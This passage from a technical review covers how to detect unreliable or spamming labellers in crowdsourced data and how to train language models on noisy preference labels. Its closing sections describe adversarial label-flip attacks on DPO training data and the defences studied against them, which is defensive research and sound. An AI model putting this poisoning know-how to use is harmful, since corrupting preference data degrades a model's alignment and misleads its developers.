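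Removing nobody classifies 85 per cent of the DICES labellers and 81 per cent of the survey workers correctly, because that many were not spammers. A filter can beat this baseline only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers. No filter beat it on the survey. On DICES, MACE and kappa beat it as long as they removed fewer than 10 per cent of the labellers. They did best when they removed 2–4 per cent, which is at most five people, although the crowd had 19 spammers. CrowdTruth soon fell below the baseline, as random removal did.

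The filters also narrowed the range of opinion. The researchers measured entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives an item the same label and rises as the labels spread out. Entropy generally fell as the filters removed more people, fastest under CrowdTruth, but not when the researchers removed people at random. CrowdTruth also reduced the standard deviation of the labels in both datasets, while MACE and kappa reduced it only in the survey.

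Under every method, the average label eventually drifted away from the non-spammers' average. On the survey, the drift was small until about 5 per cent of labellers had been removed. On DICES, CrowdTruth caused drift much sooner than the other methods. Fleisig and colleagues conclude that removing fewer than 5 per cent of labellers works best. The true shares of spammers were 15 and 19 per cent, so a project that knew its exact share and removed that many labellers would have removed too many.

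Most of the flagged labellers resembled everyone else in both their scores and the entropy of their answers. Those who stood out were less random than honest labellers because they gave nearly the same answer to everything. This pattern was clearest in DICES, where it comes partly from how Aroyo and colleagues chose whom to flag. They excluded people who, for example, had given every conversation the same label or had worked suspiciously fast, so some of their spammers were bound to have low entropy. Huang and colleagues looked for spam in the answers to compulsory free-text questions, which doesn't by itself favour labellers with low entropy.

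Tests with simulated spammers help explain why the filters failed. When the spammers answered at random, all three filters beat the baseline, and they were most accurate when they removed as many people as there were spammers. When the spammers always gave the most common answer, MACE performed perfectly on DICES, but kappa and CrowdTruth failed there, and all three failed on the survey. Most of the survey's questions had the same most common answer, so MACE rated people who always gave it as highly competent.

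Kappa's failure on DICES is surprising, because a constant labeller has a kappa of exactly 0 with anyone whose answers vary. Kappa is undefined (0/0) for two constant labellers who give the same answer, so the result may depend on how the software scored those pairs.

### Predictable to whom?

A labeller can be easy to predict from one group's labels and impossible to predict from another's. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) reanalysed SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

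| Ratings compared | Correlation across the four qualities |
|---|---|
| One crowdworker with the average of the other four | 0.61–0.63 |
| One expert with the average of the other two | 0.60–0.93 |
| The experts' average with the crowdworkers' average | 0.01–0.07 |

Both panels were reliable by the usual standards, and checking either one on its own would reveal few problems. But the experts' ratings barely predict the crowdworkers' ratings. If a project pooled all eight people, the crowdworkers would be the majority, and a method that trusts the larger group would probably flag the experts as unreliable.

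Between 11 and 16 per cent of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings depended on which article was being summarised, so they were not answering at random. But only about 1 per cent depended on which of the 16 systems had written the summary, which is no more than chance would produce. For the experts, that figure was 18–34 per cent. However consistent the crowd's ratings are, they are therefore useless for comparing summarising systems.

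Narayanan doesn't identify the cause or claim that the experts were right. Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts rated twice and saw one another's first ratings before the second round. The crowdworkers may have read the instructions the same way, taken the same shortcut or had something else in common. Peer-based scoring rewards all of these equally, so a project has to decide whose judgement it wants before it can interpret the scores.

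### Giving each group its own answer

One reply to the objection is to drop the assumption that each item has one correct label. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) extends MACE so that each item has a separate correct label for each group of labellers. In the model, a person still answers either in earnest or from habit, but an earnest answer is now the correct one for that person's group. In the example with offensive comments, both groups would count as perfectly careful.

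The researchers simulated 150 labellers, 80 per cent in a majority group and 20 per cent in a minority, who together gave five labels to each of 500 items. They varied how often the groups disagreed and how often people answered at random. NUTMEG's estimates of the labellers' competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with their true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE. NUTMEG also recovered most of the minority's labels, while the standard methods got more of them wrong as the groups disagreed more often.

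The method needs many labels when a group is small. If the minority makes up 30 per cent of the crowd, five labels per item are enough to recover its views with 92 per cent accuracy. If it makes up 10 per cent, more than 15 are needed. With five randomly chosen labellers, 59 per cent of items would have no labeller from a group that small. Ivey and colleagues therefore advise recruiting for coverage of each group instead of simply buying more labels.

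On real data, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels matched each group's ratings of politeness better than classifiers trained on MACE's labels or on all the raw labels, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues think opinions about offensiveness may not have differed between demographic groups in those data.

Project organisers must also know which group each worker belongs to. Asking workers is unreliable, because 52 per cent of those in Huang and colleagues' survey said that they answer questions about age untruthfully, and 42 per cent said the same about gender. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups people by how much they agree with one another. This requires no personal questions, but colluders also agree with one another, as do people who copy answers from the same language model. A clustering method could treat the shared answers of each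 such group as correct for that group and rate its members as excellent labellers.

### Asking the same person twice

A labeller with a settled view should give the same answer when shown an item again, while one who guesses often won't. This test doesn't require comparing labellers with one another. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) gave crowdworkers 50 items from each of four language tasks, all items on which earlier labellers had disagreed, and repeated them two weeks later.

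People repeated their own answers 74 per cent of the time and matched one another's 67 per cent of the time. The most consistent person repeated 82 per cent and the least consistent 68 per cent, so the test did not sharply separate good labellers from bad ones. It could still catch someone who guessed at random. On a yes-or-no task with 20 repeated items, an honest person who repeats 74 per cent of their answers would typically score between 64 and 84 per cent, and a random guesser between 39 and 61 per cent. The test would miss someone who gave every item the same label, because they would score 100 per cent.

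Abercrombie and colleagues had also hoped to identify the reasons for disagreement. They expected people to be consistent with themselves but not with others on subjective items, and inconsistent with both on ambiguous ones. Two researchers then judged whether each item was subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their judgements were not significantly related to the pattern of agreement, and the two researchers often disagreed with each other. With only 16 labellers, the study could have missed a modest effect.

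Filtering out inconsistent raters can shift the labels as much as filtering out dissenters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied 0-to-100 ratings of how harmful requests to an AI system were. They counted a rater as inconsistent on two similar requests if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of the requests, because consistent raters tended to rate requests as more harmful.

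Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that unstable answers bias the results. But they compared similar requests, not identical ones, so some people may have seen a real difference between them. They also didn't test whether a model trained on the filtered ratings would be better.

Having people label the same items again costs as much as collecting new labels and adds no new items. It is also hard to get labellers to return after a gap long enough for them to forget their answers. Of the 30 people who began Abercrombie and colleagues' study, 16 finished both rounds.

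### Time on the task

Fleisig and colleagues suggest adding evidence from outside the labels, such as how long workers take. Most platforms already record this, so collecting it takes almost no extra work. In *Distributional Ground Truth* (2020), 298 workers marked the elements of user interfaces, and those who spent longer were more precise, with a correlation of 0.45. But 22 workers who marked nothing still logged a combined 52 hours. Huang and colleagues' respondents gave a possible reason, saying that when a task has a minimum time, workers often do something else until it has passed.

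Other studies found weaker links. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected AI-suggested labels. One analysis found no correlation between time and accuracy, and another found that slower people were more accurate. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelling tweets sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet to under nine. They spent almost the same time on tweets where they all agreed as on tweets where they all differed.

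Speed can also be a sign of skill. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had people compare pairs of 500-word stories. The researchers kept one unusually fast labeller, a professional reader who worked at a steady pace. A fixed minimum time could have excluded this person, one of the most qualified in the study. Leaving them out would have changed the overall results by no more than two percentage points.

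### Asking for reasons

The most direct way to separate an unusual view from a mistake is to ask the person to explain their label. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four trained labellers read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence in each pair supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label, and wrote a sentence to justify each. At least a month later, each labeller judged whether every explanation, including their own, made sense, without being shown who wrote it.

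The labellers approved 89 per cent of their own explanations, and a majority of their peers approved 83 per cent. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had chosen it rejected their own explanation for it. After they removed these errors, the average item still had 1.5 acceptable labels.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels in these data by how few of the four people had chosen them, rarest first. Of the top 100 labels, 42 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random selection. For each of the other 58, at least one person who had chosen the label still stood by it. Ranking by the peers' opinions of the explanations found 47 errors in the top 100, and GPT-4, which also read the explanations, found 46.

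To get this extra accuracy, each labeller spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or roughly five minutes per item. Language models can do some of this work, and *EVADE* (2025) uses them to write explanations and to check them. But a model's explanation can show only that a label is defensible, not that the labeller had a reason for it.

People may also be too forgiving of their own answers. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that on ambiguous items, labellers departed from the consensus more often but were less likely to judge their own answers wrong. They may have held coherent minority views or failed to notice their mistakes.

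Written reasons can expose labellers who make no effort. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) asked labellers to justify their choices, and removed more than 350 who repeatedly failed this or other checks. Some had pasted in the same text again and again or seemed to have used AI to write their reasons. This check will catch fewer such labellers as AI-written reasons become harder to recognise.

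## Unreliable labellers in preference data for language models

Chatbot developers rely on labellers to read a prompt and two replies from a language model and choose the better reply. This task often has no single right answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores replies, and then train the language model to write replies that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model to make the chosen replies more likely relative to the rejected ones.

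Bad labellers are harder to detect in these data because few people judge the same pair. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI agents handle sensitive information, each training prompt has between two and six labellers, with a median of two. When only two people judge a pair, a disagreement doesn't by itself show which of them is unreliable. Many public datasets also leave out the labellers' identities, so nobody can check one person's record across many pairs.

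Labellers' preferences can also be unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their comparisons three days later and preferred the same reply in 68 per cent of 75 cases. Choices marked "slightly better" were less stable, so the researchers tested their models only on choices marked "much better". *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes scoring each labeller on several kinds of consistency, including whether their choices stay the same after a delay, a change of wording or a change in the order of the replies. Developers could then give less weight to labels from inconsistent people when training a reward model, but only if they know who gave each label.

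### The Bradley–Terry model and labeller competence

The standard model of such choices, published by Bradley and Terry in 1952, gives each item $j$ a hidden reward $r_j$. The probability that a person prefers item $w$ to item $l$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(w\succ l)=\sigma(r_w-r_l)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)}}$$

Two replies with equal rewards each have a 50 per cent chance of winning. A reply whose reward is 2 higher than the other's wins 88 per cent of the time.

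This model treats all labellers alike. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Kaustubh Shejole, Tanish Agarwal, Arpit Agarwal and Avishek Ghosh use a version that multiplies the gap by the labeller's competence $\beta_t$, a number from −1 to 1:

$$P(w\succ l\mid t)=\sigma\big(\beta_t(r_w-r_l)\big)$$

For a gap of 2, a labeller with competence 0.5 chooses the better reply with probability $\sigma(0.5\times2)=\sigma(1)$, or 73 per cent. The table gives the results for other values.

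| Competence | Kind of labeller | Chance of choosing the better reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Careful | 88% |
| 0.5 | Less careful | 73% |
| 0 | Random | 50% |
| −0.5 | Often inverting | 27% |
| −1 | Inverting | 12% |

Even a labeller with competence 1 makes mistakes, mostly when the gap between the two replies is small. With a gap of 0.2, they would choose the worse reply 45 per cent of the time. The model resembles GLAD, except that the size of the gap determines how easy a pair is.

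The older Crowd-BT model, from 2013, instead assumes that each labeller reverses a fixed share of their judgements. A labeller who reverses 20 per cent would also be right about 73 per cent of the time on a pair with a gap of 2. But on an obvious pair with a gap of 6, they would be right only 80 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for someone with competence 0.5. Crowd-BT therefore suits labellers who sometimes don't read the replies, while the competence model suits those who read them but struggle with close calls.

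An honest labeller who likes short replies in a crowd that likes long ones could get a negative competence score. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024), which covers choices between short stretches of an AI agent's behaviour, looks for groups of people who consistently differ from the majority, to distinguish them from people who answer at random.

### Predicting a choice that nobody else has made

Peers can help predict a labeller's choice even if none of them judged the same pair. Suppose other labellers have not compared replies A and C, but their comparisons put A's reward 1 above B's and B's 1 above C's. The gap between A and C is then 2, so a careful labeller should choose A over C 88 per cent of the time and an inverting labeller 12 per cent. If the model classes the labeller as careful, choosing A adds 0.13 nats to their unpredictability score and choosing C adds 2.1.

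*Carrot and Stick* (2024) uses the same idea for peer prediction. Earlier schemes that compare answers across several tasks assume that the tasks are interchangeable before any answers are seen, but comparisons of different pairs are not. The paper's scheme links the three comparisons among three items. If someone prefers A to B, C is more likely to beat B than to beat A, so peers' comparisons of C with A and B are evidence about that person's answer.

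This requires each item to appear in several pairs. A photograph can appear in dozens of pairs, but many preference datasets have two replies per prompt, so each reply appears in only one pair. The project then has to predict labellers' choices from the text of the replies. A reward model can do this by learning from other prompts what people tend to prefer, much as Raykar and colleagues' classifier learns from similar images.

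### Estimating rewards and competences together

Shejole and colleagues estimate rewards and competences from the same comparisons with an algorithm called BoRaEM. It is a form of EM, but the hidden quantity is not a true label. It is an artificial variable attached to each comparison, which replaces the logistic function with a quadratic one that is easy to maximise. The algorithm works as follows:

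1. Set every reward to 0 and every competence to 0.8.
2. For each comparison $i$, let $d_i$ be the winner's current reward minus the loser's, and let $\eta_i$ be $d_i$ multiplied by the labeller's competence. Then calculate

$$\kappa_i=\frac{\tanh(\eta_i/2)}{2\eta_i}$$

   This is 1/4 when $\eta_i$ is 0 and shrinks as the model becomes more certain about the pair.

3. Hold the competences fixed and update the rewards by solving a set of linear equations. Each comparison pulls the winner's reward up and the loser's down, in proportion to the labeller's competence. If the competence is negative, the pull reverses.
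4. Hold the rewards fixed and update each labeller's competence, using the comparisons that the labeller made:

$$\beta_t=\frac{\tfrac12\sum_i d_i}{1+\sum_i\kappa_i d_i^2}$$

5. Alternate between steps 3 and 4 until the estimates settle. Then shift and rescale the rewards to a standard range, and rescale the competences to match.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the likelihood barely improves.

The 1 in the denominator of step 4 comes from a prior that pulls competences towards 0. Suppose a labeller with a current competence of 0.8 has made four comparisons, each with a gap of 1, and chose the better item three times. The $d_i$ add up to 2 and each $\kappa_i$ is 0.24, so the new competence is 1/1.95, or 0.51. If the same labeller had been right in 30 of 40 such comparisons, the new competence would be 0.95.

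Changing the sign of every reward and every competence leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so this model also has a mirror-image solution. Starting every labeller's competence at 0.8 makes the first update rank items roughly by how often they won, much as EM often starts from the majority vote.

Shejole and colleagues proved that no round of the algorithm lowers the likelihood and that, with enough comparisons, steps 3 and 4 end close to the best solution for that round. But the number of comparisons needed is proportional to the number of labellers times the number of items. In their largest real dataset, that product is 37 million, about 150 times the number of comparisons the dataset contains. The theorem also assumes that rewards lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so even a careful labeller would choose the better item at most 55 per cent of the time. The case for using BoRaEM therefore rests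 mainly on experiments.

### When modelling competence pays

That dataset, FaceAge, contains 250,249 comparisons by 4,091 labellers, who chose the older of two people from photographs of their faces. The real ages of the 9,150 people photographed serve as the ground truth. In a smaller dataset, 624 labellers made 11,763 comparisons of how difficult 472 passages were to read. The table shows the percentage of pairs of items that each method ordered correctly.

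| Method | Faces | Passages | Running time on faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bradley–Terry | 79.01 | 68.04 | 1 second |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17 | 70.02 | 138 seconds |
| BoRaEM | 79.21 | 69.59 | 7 seconds |

On the faces, BoRaEM ordered only about one more pair in 500 correctly than the simple model did. The organisers had already removed labellers who failed gold questions with large age gaps, so there were probably few bad ones left to find. The gain on the passages was larger, at 1.6 percentage points, but Crowd-BT did slightly better there.

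The researchers then added simulated spammers to the faces data, each with as many comparisons as a typical real labeller. In one test the spammers chose at random, in another they always favoured one side of the screen, and in a third they inverted their answers. A fourth test mixed all three types. As the spammers' share of the crowd grew from 0 to 44.4 per cent, BoRaEM and two older algorithms with similar competence models stayed the most accurate, followed by Crowd-BT, while the simple model became much less accurate. The original labellers were the majority even at the highest share, so the tests don't show what happens when inverters outnumber everyone else.

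In simulations with 100 items, 500 labellers and no inverters, the simple model was more accurate than the model with extra parameters when there were few comparisons. The smallest simulated dataset had 2,000 comparisons, or four per labeller, which is too few to estimate each person's competence well.

BoRaEM did much better than the simple model when competences were spread evenly from −1 to 1, but this result is harder to interpret because the average competence is then close to zero, and the comparisons alone give little sign of which mirror-image ranking is right. On the faces, Shejole and colleagues also report the same performance whether every labeller's competence starts at 0.8 or at −0.8. By the formulas above, starting at −0.8 should reverse the ranking, so something other than the comparisons may be fixing its direction.

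Modelling competence is therefore most useful for a project that hasn't screened its labellers and has dozens of comparisons from each. After good screening it adds little accuracy, but it also does little harm with this much data, so a project could still use it in case the screening missed some spammers.

### Putting reliability estimates into training

BoRaEM produces a reward for each item, but it doesn't train a language model. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, build estimates of labellers' reliability into DPO. For one comparison, the usual DPO loss is

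$$L=-\ln\sigma(d),\qquad d=b\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model gives to reply $y$, and $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability it gave before training. The constant $b$ controls how far training may move the model. DPO is therefore a Bradley–Terry model with $d$ in place of the reward gap. Lowering the loss increases $d$, which moves probability from the rejected reply $y_l$ to the chosen reply $y_w$.

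If a pair's label comes from a majority vote, this loss treats a split of three to two in the same way as a unanimous vote. The new method, reliability-guided preference optimization (RGPO), changes both the labels and the weights:

1. Record each judgement as a preference for A, a preference for B or a tie.
2. Run Dawid–Skene with these three labels.
3. Drop the pairs whose most probable label is a tie.
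4. Average the diagonal of each labeller's confusion matrix to get a reliability score.
5. For each remaining pair, leave out the votes for a tie and calculate $P$, the share of the other votes that favour A, with each vote weighted by the labeller's reliability.
6. Turn this share into a measure of agreement $s$, which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split, and multiply the pair's DPO loss by the weight $\tilde s$:

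$$s=1+P\log_2P+(1-P)\log_2(1-P),\qquad \tilde s=\tfrac12\left(1+\tanh\frac{s}{\lambda}\right)$$

With $\lambda=1$ and five equally reliable labellers, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and a pair split three to two gets 0.51. The weight never falls below 0.5, so evenly split pairs still have considerable influence unless step 3 removes them. A pair with one vote for A and three for a tie counts as unanimous if step 3 keeps it.

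Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on MultiPref, which has 10,461 pairs and 227 identified labellers, and on part of HelpSteer2, which has 11,824 pairs and no labeller identities. They trained a Llama model and a Qwen model with DPO and two variants of it, SimPO and IPO. They then measured how often the models' replies beat GPT-4's in the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, with a correction for length. Before this training, the Llama model won 30.3 per cent of the time and the Qwen model 49.1 per cent.

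| Data and training method | Llama, usual | Llama, RGPO | Qwen, usual | Qwen, RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 52.0 |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5 | 63.3 | 73.1 | 80.1 |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0 | 42.9 | 54.6 | 55.8 |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8 | 31.8 | 44.3 | 46.4 |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6 | 40.3 | 31.0 | 38.5 |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7 | 38.8 | 47.6 | 48.2 |

RGPO raised the win rate in all 12 cases, though some gains are tiny. The largest gain, for Llama with SimPO on HelpSteer2, came where ordinary SimPO had made the model worse than before training. Qwen got worse with every method on HelpSteer2, and RGPO only reduced the damage. Of the 24 scores measured either without the correction for length or on a harder benchmark called Arena-Hard, RGPO lowered 4, all for Qwen.

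Most of the benefit seems to come from the new labels. For Llama with DPO on MultiPref, RGPO reached 37.5 per cent without the weights in step 6, but only 35.8 per cent with the weights and without the Dawid–Skene labels. Dawid–Skene also classed 29 per cent of the pairs as ties, against 12 per cent for a plain vote, so RGPO trained on fewer and clearer pairs. Dropping the pairs that labellers felt least confident about gave 36.1 per cent, which suggests that removing doubtful pairs explains only part of the gain.

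The reliability scores are less useful for finding bad labellers. On MultiPref, most scores lay between 0.5 and 0.8, and most labellers below 0.4 had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate. On HelpSteer2, each label's position in the list served as a stand-in for the labeller. The six positions differed in their scoring habits, and their reliability scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.70. But one position may contain labels from many people, so a low score doesn't identify a particular person.

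### Correcting for a known share of flipped labels

A project without identities can instead estimate the overall share of wrong labels and correct the loss for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes such a correction, called robust DPO or rDPO. If each label has the same probability $\epsilon$ of being flipped, the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,L(y_w,y_l)-\epsilon\,L(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

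where $L(y_w,y_l)$ is the ordinary loss for the label as reported and $L(y_l,y_w)$ is the loss for the opposite label. At $\epsilon=0.2$, the formula takes 1.33 times the first and subtracts 0.33 times the second. Averaged over correct and flipped labels, the result equals the loss on correct labels. At $\epsilon=0.4$ the factors grow to 3 and 2, so chance variation in the data has a much larger effect, and at 0.5 the formula divides by zero. The guide puts most real error rates between 5 and 20 per cent.

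Preference labels are usually more likely to be flipped on some pairs of replies than on others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses features of the replies, such as their length, to estimate how likely each label is to be wrong. In its tests, DPO and SimPO declined fastest as the share of flipped labels rose. rDPO and two other robust methods declined less, and the paper's own method declined least.

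### A reliability weight for each comparison

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, go further and give every comparison its own weight $w$ between 0 and 1. If the language model currently gives probability $p$ to the reported label being right, their method, RW-DPO, assumes that the labeller reports it with probability

$$wp+(1-w)(1-p)$$

A weight of 1 trusts the label, 1/2 ignores it and 0 reverses it. Suppose the model thinks a label has only a 10 per cent chance of being right. The formula gives 0.1 at a weight of 1, 0.5 at 1/2 and 0.9 at 0, so lowering the weight always explains a surprising label better. To prevent the method from explaining away every surprise, RW-DPO charges a penalty for weights below 1. It works in four steps:

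1. Train the model with ordinary DPO and set every weight to 1.
2. Measure how strongly the model agrees or disagrees with each label, relative to the typical spread of these values.
3. Keep a weight of 1 if the model agrees or disagrees only mildly. Otherwise lower the weight, and lower it further for stronger disagreement.
4. Train again with the new weights, and repeat steps 2 to 4.

It is hard to tell from a single label whether someone flipped it. Luo and colleagues proved that, if flipped and unflipped labels are equally common, even a detector that knows the true gap $d$ between two replies will misclassify a label with probability at least $1/(1+e^{|d|})$. For a gap of 2, that is 12 per cent, which is also how often a careful labeller chooses the worse reply. To find every flip among 10,000 comparisons, every gap would have to be about 9 or more, and a careful labeller would then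 choose the worse reply only about once in 10,000 times.

The researchers tested RW-DPO on a small language model, using 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset whose labels come from an AI model. They reversed up to 30 per cent of the labels at random. They compared RW-DPO with DPO, rDPO, cDPO (a simpler correction) and *PLC-DPO* (2026), which estimates how likely each label is to be correct, flipped or a tie. They gave rDPO and cDPO the true share of flipped labels. The table shows how often each trained model's replies beat those of a model trained by DPO on the original labels, according to a separate reward model.

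| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO outperformed DPO even when the researchers flipped no labels, so part of their advantage is unrelated to the added errors. Some of this advantage may come from labels that were already doubtful. In *PLC-DPO*, 22.9 per cent of the labels on 8,000 unaltered UltraFeedback pairs conflicted with an independent reward model's scores.

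A method can train good models without detecting flipped labels well. RW-DPO lowered the weights of only 30–31 per cent of the flipped labels, and of 11–13 per cent of the others. PLC-DPO trained equally good models, but in Luo and colleagues' measurements its corrections fell on flipped labels no more often than chance would predict. However, *PLC-DPO* reports an AUC of 0.73 for detecting flipped labels when 20 per cent are flipped. The results may differ because the AUC uses estimates gathered throughout training, while Luo and colleagues examined only the final model, which had had time to learn some of the wrong labels.

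Weak evidence about single comparisons could still expose a bad labeller if the project recorded who made each comparison. If RW-DPO's rates also held for individuals who each made 100 comparisons, the method would flag about 30 (give or take 5) labels from someone who inverted every label and about 12 (give or take 3) from a careful person. Publishing an anonymous code for each labeller would allow this check without revealing who they are.

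### Deliberately flipped preferences

Random errors partly cancel out, but an adversary can choose errors that add up. *SquareχPO* (2025) points out that the guarantee for rDPO covers only random flips at a known rate. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) uses a stricter model of corruption, in which the adversary can inspect the data before choosing a share of the labels to change. Fitting a single flip rate offers no guarantee against such an adversary.

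Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, designed a defence that removes the $K$ pairs where a wrong label could change the training most. It calculates this effect for each pair before training and doesn't try to find the flipped labels. The project team sets $K$ as an upper limit on the number of flips. A softer version gives these pairs less weight instead of removing them.

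The guarantee limits how far the resulting model can be from one trained by DPO on the correct labels, whichever $K$ or fewer labels the adversary flipped. The limit has one part for the good data that the defence removes and another for the flips that it misses. With $N$ pairs in total, the missed flips can change the average training step by at most

$$\frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

where $\delta$ is the largest change that a single flip among the remaining pairs could cause. If $K$ is 30 per cent of the data, this comes to 0.43 times $\delta$. The proof applies to a simple class of models whose preferences depend linearly on fixed features of the text, so it doesn't cover the full training of a large language model.

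In the main experiments, the researchers flipped 30 per cent of 160,000 training pairs, which they call a severe stress test, not an estimate of how common such attacks are. They used KL divergence to measure how far each resulting model was from one trained on correct labels. The divergence is 0 when each reply is as probable under one model as under the other. When the flips fell on the pairs that the defence removes, the defence reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018, and the softer version reduced it to 0.064. The defence helped much less against an adversary who chose labels to steer the model towards a particular goal. Adding it to a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point reduced the divergence from 0.130 to 0.118.

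The defence can also do harm if few labels are wrong, because losing good pairs can do more damage than the flips would have. If the adversary flips more than $K$ labels, the guarantee no longer holds. Yang and colleagues combined the defence with the penalty and found lower divergence than with plain DPO on three datasets when 20 to 30 per cent of the labels were flipped. At smaller shares, the defence could do more harm than good.

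Some labellers may misreport their preferences to get a model that suits them better. Someone who mildly prefers short replies could choose the shorter one every time, to pull the model further in that direction than honest answers would. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training method strategyproof if no labeller can expect to get a model they like better by reporting false preferences, whatever the other labellers report. A weaker version allows a small gain. Both versions concern what labellers can expect before they choose, so someone might still benefit from changing a particular answer afterwards.
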